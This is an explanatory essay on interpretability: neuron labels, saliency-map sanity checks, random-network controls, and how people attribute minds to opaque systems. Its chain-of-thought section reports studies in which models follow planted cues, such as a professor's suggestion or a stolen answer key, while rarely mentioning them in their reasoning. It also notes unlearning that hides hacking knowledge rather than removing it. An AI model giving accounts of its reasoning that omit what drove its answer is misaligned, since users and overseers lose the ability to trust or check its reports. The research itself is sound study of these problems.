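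All of these results also depend on the text researchers run through the model. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want explanations mainly for situations nobody has seen yet, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they would be most useful. It proposes testing these descriptions on gibberish, on puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt, on the instructions companies give their models, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Until somebody runs those tests, the 95% figure has been shown only for familiar text. A neuron's usual function may be a poor guide to what it does during an attack designed to produce unusual behaviour.

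### Two studies from Anthropic

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published some of the best independent evidence so far in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use, so its contribution can vary only in strength and sign.

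One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The older method, which looks only at the inputs that activate a neuron, would make this one seem to respond to a mix of unrelated topics. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name.

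Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a model. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so there is no single place where the model stores it. Because the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, a person could still read how the model recalled the fact, but had to follow several routes to do so.

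The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

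The most useful result concerns "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Several public models scored worse on questions about hacking after this training. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. An evaluator could not have learned this from the test scores alone, but could learn it from a partial reading of the model.

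### Does labelling every part explain the whole?

Labeling every neuron correctly would not be enough to explain what a network does. The hidden units in the small network from the first section have perfect labels: h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 detects when both are on. But someone who knew only this couldn't say what the network does, because that also depends on the output weights, which can change without affecting either label.

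The connections matter in large models too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes features that have similar labels, but only one of them changes what the model writes when researchers increase its activation. The connections from a feature to later parts of the model help predict which one will. In the modular-addition network, researchers had accurate formulas for most of the hidden units and still got one step of the method wrong.

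In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, notes that people still argue about what this nervous system does and why, and compares it with a language model whose weights are public. Researchers can look inside both but don't yet fully understand what they see.

The map did help to explain particular behaviours, such as the worm's reflex when touched. A worm backs away when touched on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues combined knowledge of the wiring with experiments in which they killed individual neurons with a laser, and worked out which cells sense the touch and which pass the signal on to drive movement in each direction. They could then say how the worm's response would change if a given cell were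 missing.

The map was much less informative about the worm as a whole. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

Language models don't present that difficulty. The worm's map omitted the strength of many connections and those chemical signals, whereas a model's weights are complete. Researchers studying models are therefore better off than the biologists were, and they can repeat an experiment as often as they like on an exact copy. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that knowing a network's mathematics is like knowing every connection and every activation in a human brain without knowing what they mean.

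In other ways, researchers studying language models are worse off than biologists studying the worm C. elegans. Qwen3-32B has more than 5,000 times as many neurons as the worm, and much of its computation happens in attention, outside those neurons. Biologists also had a short list of behaviours to explain, such as crawling, feeding and laying eggs, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do.

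Labels may supply the vocabulary for explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. By its definition, such an explanation must describe causes and mechanisms and be open to refutation. Anyone could refute the label "*Titanic*" by showing that the neuron doesn't fire on passages about the ship, but the label does not describe a mechanism. Researchers also have to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of what a circuit is.

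Labels are still useful. The touch reflex would have been much harder to explain without names for the cells, and labelled neurons should likewise make it quicker to investigate one suspicious behaviour in a model. But the share of neurons with labels is a poor measure of how much behaviour anyone can explain. A better measure would be how often people can use the labels and connections to predict what the model will do with an unusual prompt, or after a change to many neurons at once, before they run it.

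The 73% repair is a step towards such a measure, but only for one neuron at a time. Researchers could extend it by replacing every neuron's activations with estimates based on its description. If the model still translated contracts correctly, the descriptions would contain most of what the neurons do. But a person who read the descriptions of all 286,000 neurons that matter for one token might still be unable to explain the result, like Beisbart's Susan, who checked every step of a calculation and couldn't say why it came out as it did.

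## Explanations that do not match the system

The image classifier described earlier often labelled a photograph "horse" because a line of text in the corner named the photo's source. That reason sounds absurd, but a more sensible-sounding explanation, such as that the classifier recognized the legs and the mane, would often be wrong.

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the people who receive it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) starts from a similar definition by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. People can easily judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they can't directly check whether it is faithful to a process that nobody understands. This is a particular problem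 for *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. A method that always gave plausible explanations would look successful even if they had nothing to do with how the model worked.

### Maps that ignore the network

A feature-attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, software usually displays the scores as colours over the pixels. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the model's score for "bird" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training calculates the same kind of rate of change, or slope, for weights instead of pixels. Other methods adjust the slopes to make the maps less noisy, for example by multiplying each slope by the brightness of its pixel.

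Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drawing the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognized one should change. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize.

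Maps made from the plain slopes changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer of the network. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

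Methods that multiply slopes by brightness gave a mixed result, and five pixels are enough to show why. The slopes here are made up.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope, trained network | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Slope, random network | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

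A black pixel scores zero whatever the network does. If the map shows only the size of the scores, both networks appear to rely on pixels 3 and 4, because that is where the picture is. The signs of the scores differ, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps no longer resembled each other once they took signs into account. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have missed the difference.

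Passing the control is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. The researchers who studied the horse classifier had stronger evidence, because they also edited the pictures and saw the label change.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found active regions in its brain. These were false alarms, which arose because the analysis tested many regions without allowing for chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50.

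*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Interpretability researchers have reported such findings for attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these findings, but others remain because a network with random weights can carry real information about its input without having learned anything.

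Probes are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, to detect whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But they also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than the copies. A review that contains the word "awful" is probably negative, and random layers scramble the numbers that represent the word without erasing them, so the probe itself can learn to recognize the word.

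BERT may still encode information about sentiment. The control separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the words. In a different model, the trained layers did add information, since probes on its last layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places significantly better than probes on random layers did. Such comparisons take fairly little compute. If a trained network beats all of 20 random copies, the estimated probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

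In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features (see the previous section). They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features, then used its descriptions to judge which words activated them. In many settings, especially with the larger models, its accuracy was about as high for the random copies as for the trained models.

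Unlike the trained models' features, those from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and didn't become more complex in later layers. The autoencoders had found real structure in the random networks, but it mostly reflected individual tokens. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for descriptions of neurons is a similar kind of score, so it also needs to be compared with results from random networks. Their other test measured how well a description could repair the damage from removing a neuron. It is harder to pass by accident, because a random network's predictions aren't accurate to begin with.

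### Several explanations for one network

Even when a network has learned its task, the available tests may not identify a single correct explanation of how it works. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units called A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is on. One researcher switches B off, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches A off and concludes that B does. Each explanation reproduces every output with a single unit, so the two are equally accurate and equally simple.

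Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when several different values of it would produce the same data. The researchers' explanations are non-identifiable until someone does another experiment. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving the one that includes both units.

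Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network that, like the nine-number network in the first section, detects when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each. They tried every possible part of it and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read the units in each part as logical steps. One reading might be "at least one input is on, and not both", and another "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Each part had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. For networks with five units per hidden layer, the median was 910,000.

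These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. A part counted if it worked with everything else removed, whether or not the whole network relied on it, and many of the readings must have been very similar. A stricter search, which required the steps of a proposed algorithm to respond to interventions in the same way as the network's units, still found 159 matches for just two candidate algorithms. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations. That is mildly encouraging for large models, but nobody can list every explanation of a large model to check whether the pattern holds.

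Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Whether that is true depends on what people want to control. Suppose the network with units A and B had a dangerous ability instead of a harmless one. If a safety team deleted A because a perfectly accurate explanation attributed the ability to A, the network would still have the ability.

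*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would also report how much the explanation changes with different data or random seeds, and whether the method finds a similar explanation in a randomized network. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. More kinds of experiment can only shrink that list. In a large network, however, researchers often don't know which experiments would tell the explanations apart, and the proposal offers no general way to find them.

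### Can the explanation predict anything?

A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that searches ordinary use for odd behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that with the inputs 10 and 2 the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating system renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The misleading names therefore caused most of the errors, although nothing in Gemma's answer indicated this.

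Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's method of turning activations into English. None of the tools improved its predictions. The English descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

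The result is a reason not to treat a list of relevant concepts as an explanation of why something happened. It doesn't show that the tools are useless, since similar ones have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The test also excluded tools that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

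### Asking the model

Language models can also write their own explanations. Many now produce a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can help to produce the answer. Whether it includes what mattered most is a separate question, which researchers usually test by slipping in a cue:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
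2. They ask it again with a cue that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the professor.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added several cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, including worked examples in which the right answer was always option A and a remark in which the user suggested an answer. When the cues favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

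Newer *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought, mention such cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the cue was a black square beside one of the options. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17% to 35% of the cases where it changed their answer, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest rate of the other models. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of cue in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

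Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size had little to do with its rate, and the kind of cue mattered more. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79% of cases, the professor in 54%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 36%. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the cue.

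These percentages are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this experiment and 39% in Chen's. Young worded some cues more explicitly than Chen did, and the percentage also depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a cue. A second way of classifying the same R1 transcripts gave 95%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and found that all of them still followed the cues, though the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. Anthropic had written that such tests no longer worked on its recent models because those models hardly ever followed the cues. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong cues, and they rarely mentioned the cues in their reasoning. However, OpenAI shows only a summary of that reasoning, so the cue may sometimes have appeared in the full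 text.

In all 30 models, the reasoning also acknowledged cues less often when they pointed to the right answer than when they pointed to a wrong one. The share of cases in which the reasoning both mentioned the cue and relied on it was typically 34 percentage points lower, and the share in which it mentioned the cue at all was typically about 21 points lower. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since a model might simply solve the problem on its second try. When Redwood Research dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the 34-point gap shrank to 19 points.

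### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short text must leave out most of a network's computation, so leaving out the cue doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. They took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the cue.

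The researchers also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor as the cue, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning him at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that the model could produce a fuller account, but a person who reads only one chain of thought could easily miss it, since a model that mentions the professor 13% of the time would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts. With black squares or hidden labels as the cue, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

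The distinction is fair, but the explanation is still inadequate for some purposes. If a patient's remark influenced a medical answer, someone checking whether the answer rests on evidence needs to know about the remark, even if every sentence in the reasoning is true.

Asking a model whether it noticed a hint doesn't settle whether it knowingly left the hint out of its explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, which mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question was still part of the text they were processing, so a yes may show only that a model could find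 the hint when told to look for one.

It is better to ask for a statement that somebody can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Anyone can run the edited text and see whether the classification changes. Larger models succeeded substantially more often. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This also improved their predictions about the effect of removing cues, which they hadn't been trained to make. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results.

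### What readers add

A faithful explanation can still leave people with false beliefs about the system, partly because people are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated themselves lower after trying to write out how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They did not find it for procedures such as baking biscuits, so people seem to be better at judging whether they know how to do something than whether they understand why something works.

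In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with explanations of AI. They gave people without technical training attribution scores for individual predictions and let them work out how the model behaved in general. The participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it. They had apparently mistaken explanations of single decisions for an explanation of the whole system.

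People overestimate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones. In 2022 Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood the way either a person or an algorithm made a decision, then to explain it and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell further when the decision-maker was a person. The researchers attribute this to projection, in which people assume that others decide as they would themselves. People may make the same assumption about a model whose chain of thought reads like human reasoning, though the experiments didn't test this.

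People also read answers into explanations that don't contain them. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that decided whether to raise a customer's credit limit. The participants generally interpreted the explanations correctly when the information they wanted was there. When it was missing, they often filled the gap with a guess about how the explanation worked, without realizing they were guessing.

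People may misread a negative attribution score as a sign that the applicant should increase the item it belongs to. Suppose a bank's model adds 1 point for each year of an applicant's credit history and subtracts 4 for each missed payment. A common kind of attribution score compares the applicant with the average customer. If the average customer has ten years of history and one missed payment, an applicant with two years and three missed payments gets −8 for each item. Both scores are faithful to the model, but a longer history would raise this applicant's total and more missed payments would lower it.

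When people drew conclusions that an explanation didn't support, offering more explanations on a dashboard or through an ordinary chatbot didn't reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people when an explanation can't answer their question, and why, and then gives them one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, people who used it were significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions.

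## Why people attribute minds and abilities to systems they cannot explain

When an explanation leaves out what people want to know, they often fill the gap with a guess. Somebody who talks to a chatbot has a very large gap to fill, and may fill it with the thing they know best that talks, which is a human mind. They may then credit the system with an ability it doesn't have at the time, an error known as *over-attribution*. The argument that opacity causes this error goes as follows:

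1. The user has no account of how the system works.
2. The user still needs to predict what it will do.
3. The models that come most easily to hand are a human mind and magic.
4. Those models bring in abilities that the system has not shown.
5. So opacity produces over-attribution.

When a chatbot writes a moving letter of condolence, a user who thinks of the chatbot as a person may expect it to remember the bereaved family next week, because a person who wrote that letter would. Some chatbots keep a record of earlier conversations and others don't, and the user can't tell from the letter which kind wrote it.

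### ELIZA before and after the explanation

The first premise is that users lack an explanation of how the system works, and the argument rests on the assumption that having one would make a difference. The classic evidence for this comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. People often call it the first chatbot, although *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Its best-known set of rules imitates a psychotherapist.

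Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how the rules work. The program scans a sentence for keywords and tries the patterns that belong to the keyword it finds. One pattern for "you" looks for any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It divides the sentence "It seems that you hate me" into four parts:

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

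The program throws away the first part, prints the stock phrase "What makes you think I", adds part 3, and finishes with "you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't depend on the meaning of "hate". "It seems that you blorp me" would produce "What makes you think I blorp you", and "I told you to call me" would produce "What makes you think I to call you".

When a sentence contains no keyword, Weizenbaum's program ELIZA prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. In his sample conversation, the user says near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, after a remark about her father, she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend making her come here. It returned to the earlier sentence because it found no keyword in "Bullies", but the question looks like an insight into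 her relations with men.

Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains a seemingly intelligent program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". He said that observers then think they could have written it, and see it as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes how his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA. She had watched him work on it for months and surely knew that it was only a program. Her reaction suggests that knowing something is a program isn't enough to stop people from treating it as a confidant. It doesn't show that an explanation of how the program works would also fail to stop them, because she may never have learned ELIZA's rules.

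Even people who know a system's rules may see it as lifelike. Turkle, in *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, draws on two decades of observing and interviewing children as they used computers. Some used StarLogo, a programming language that controls hundreds of creatures on a screen at once. They could tell simulated termites to pick up a wood chip if they bumped into one while carrying nothing, and to put down the chip they were carrying if they bumped into another. The termites then built piles, although no rule mentioned piles. Children who knew all the rules still found such results almost magical and thought them lifelike. If they ordered the creatures to gather in a group, the result didn't seem lifelike at all.

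The children had an account of the mechanism but couldn't connect it to the behaviour. The first premise must therefore mean that users lack an account of how the mechanism produces the behaviour. Many people who have heard that a language model predicts the next word are in the same position, since they can't work out from that fact alone whether the model can check a contract.

People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a system has no real ability because they can explain how it works. They have an almost complete explanation of the network that adds on a circle, and it still adds. Learning ELIZA's rules was a good reason to be less impressed by the program because anyone could use them to write sentences it would mishandle, not simply because it had rules.

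### When users need a prediction

The second premise, that users need to predict the system, is less obvious than it sounds, because most people get by knowing only how to operate it. An article in The American Prospect observes that "transparent" has changed its meaning in talk about computers: people now use the word when they can see how to make something work, not when they know how it works. As long as the system keeps working, they can expect it to do what it did last time without a theory of what is inside.

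People feel the need to attribute a mind to a system when it stops working as expected. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. Drivers think no more about it if it starts, but if it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it.

Turkle saw something similar on a beach around 1980. Merlin was an electronic toy that played noughts and crosses. It usually followed the best strategy, but its designers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes. Robert, aged seven, watched a friend beat it with a trick and then tried the same trick. This time Merlin made no mistake, and the game ended in a draw. Robert called it a cheater and threw it into the sand.

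The rule behind Merlin's behaviour was very simple, and hearing it would probably have settled the matter. But Robert had played against the toy before without needing the rule, and he looked for an explanation only when the toy surprised him. Not all his friends accepted the explanation he found. Jenny, aged six, objected that "knowing is part of cheating", so a machine that knew nothing couldn't cheat.

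If this is right, opacity alone does little to make people attribute minds to systems. When a system behaves as expected, as a good spam filter does, its users have no reason to wonder what it is thinking, even if nobody can explain how it works.

### Why a mind, and why magic

According to Turkle, children explain computer toys in psychological terms because they can't find a physical explanation. A child can look at a bicycle's pedals and gears to learn how it works, but behind the back of a computer toy are a chip, a battery and some wires, which don't show the child how it works. So children ask whether the toy knows things, has feelings or cheats.

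Adults have more mental models to choose from. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) argue in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people see minds in things partly in order to predict them, but concede that this won't happen if the thing brings a better-fitting concept to mind. For instance, a user might think of a chatbot as a search engine and wrongly assume that every answer comes from a document, without attributing a mind or magic to it.

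People also see minds in things for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a psychology review, lists three main causes: the knowledge about humans that a thing brings to mind, the desire for company, and the desire to understand and control one's surroundings. Only the last is part of the argument from opacity. Lonely people are more inclined to describe their pets and gadgets as humanlike, whether or not they know how the gadgets work. The causes may also lead people to see different kinds of mind. In *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) tested the idea that people who want company attend to what a thing can feel, while people who want to predict it attend to what it can plan and do.

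The causes are especially hard to separate with chatbots, because they are opaque but also write in the first person and apologize for their mistakes, which would make people think of a human being anyway. Turkle found that by the 1990s children had learned to call computers "just machines" but still attributed intentions and ideas to them, and that their use of the word "machine" had come to include things with a psychology.

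Campolo and Crawford (2020) use their title, *Enchanted Determinism*, for a way of talking about deep learning that presents the systems as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and character. The paper contrasts this with what the sociologist Max Weber called disenchantment, the modern belief that people can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet even specialists can't fully explain its results.

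Much of the quoted magical language comes from specialists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that building successful applications took a good deal of "black art". This is a problem for an argument that starts from the user's ignorance, unless experts count as ignorant too. They do on the question Russell was discussing. He went on to say that nobody knew why it was so easy to train a good predictor on images or speech, which is an honest statement about learning opacity and doesn't credit the networks with anything they hadn't done.

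The second claim does more harm. A person who accepts that a network detects patterns no human can see may also accept its prediction about a stranger's character, as some people did with the network said to detect sexual orientation from faces. It is hard to show that a prediction is baseless when nobody can explain it, and Campolo and Crawford argue that this shields the designers from responsibility. Their evidence is what people said and wrote, so it can't be used to estimate how many readers came to believe in abilities that weren't there.

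Campolo and Crawford also note that this kind of talk flourishes when systems succeed. Epley's driver and the boy with the toy, by contrast, saw a mind when something went wrong. Perhaps people scold machines that let them down and marvel at machines that exceed their expectations. If so, "a human mind, or magic" covers two reactions with different causes, and we have no reason to assume that both lead to the same mistakes.

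### When it is right to ascribe beliefs

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that attributing a mind to a machine was often sensible rather than the beginning of an error. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He adds that it is most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely, so on his view opacity is a good reason to talk about what a system believes.

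McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. He credits it with only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and with one goal, to keep the room all right. He admits that nobody needs to attribute beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. It provoked the philosopher John Searle, who called it his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

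McCarthy's own heating system is a better example. One day it was too hot upstairs. Either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. In fact, neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. By describing the system in terms of believing and trying, the household could list a few places to look without consulting a wiring diagram.

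He argues that such talk can be worthwhile even for someone who has a program's complete code. Simulating the program might take a billion times too long, and no finite number of simulations would yield a general statement about how it behaves, whereas ascribing a few well-chosen beliefs and goals to it might.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar view and called it the *intentional stance*. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designers built it to do. They can also work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can be fairly sure it will take an undefended queen. Dennett doesn't think every such description is useful. We could say that a lectern believes it is already in the best place and wants to stay there.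 This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could have predicted that without mentioning beliefs.

McCarthy and Dennett seem right that attributing beliefs to a machine isn't a mistake in itself. A chatbot user who says "it thinks I mean the other Cambridge" and rephrases the question has diagnosed the problem correctly. The user can do this without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

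But they allow such attributions only under certain conditions. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities separately, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind", and prefers the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what the machine does. He ascribes to a thermostat no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. People who over-attribute see one or two abilities in a system and assume it has the rest of a mind.

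Weizenbaum describes how users of his chatbot ELIZA attributed understanding to it. He had it imitate a psychiatrist because the psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", you assume the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the missing knowledge, insight and reasoning themselves, and nothing in the conversation contradicted them.

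When a person has one ability, it is usually safe to assume they have related ones. Someone who can explain a difficult clause in a contract can almost certainly also count the clauses. The fourth premise is most plausible if it means that people expect abilities to be connected in machines as they are in human beings. Researchers have measured some of the resulting errors, which the next section describes. As stated, the premise also implies that seeing a mind or magic in a system leads people to think it more capable, which experiments have tested.

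### Experiments with unpredictable devices

Waytz and colleagues ran six studies on whether people see minds in things in order to make sense of them. They began by surveying students about their own computers. The more often a computer had problems, the more its owner felt that it had a mind of its own. The correlation was 0.52 among 49 students, and 0.34 among another 63 who were asked about beliefs and desires. Other differences between faulty and reliable computers could explain this, so the next four studies were experiments.

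In one of them, 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Half the participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away when they pressed the snooze button or to jump on top of them. The others read that it would do one or the other. Each person saw 15 predictable gadgets and 15 unpredictable ones, and rated how much each had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. They were told to take these words literally.

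The table gives the average ratings from all four experiments. A rating of 1 meant "not at all".

| Experiment | Participants | Scale | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets | 32 | 1 to 7 | Unpredictable 2.02, predictable 1.69 |
| The same gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | Unpredictable 2.73, predictable 1.58 |
| Robot that answers yes or no | 55 | 1 to 5 | Half yes 1.87, mostly yes 1.57, mostly no 1.26 |
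| Videos of a household robot | 63 | 1 to 7 | Paid to predict it 2.20, not paid 1.65 |

When participants thought about the unpredictable gadgets, brain scans showed more activity in a region that people use to consider what others are thinking. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that participants weren't merely speaking figuratively when they attributed minds to the gadgets. The same region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

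In the experiment with the yes-or-no robot, visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten questions to Asimo, a humanoid robot, and a computer chose the answers at random. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, and others got eight of one and two of the other. Those who got the even mixture attributed the most mind to the robot. The difference was significant when the researchers compared the even mixture with both uneven ones together, but not with "mostly yes" alone.

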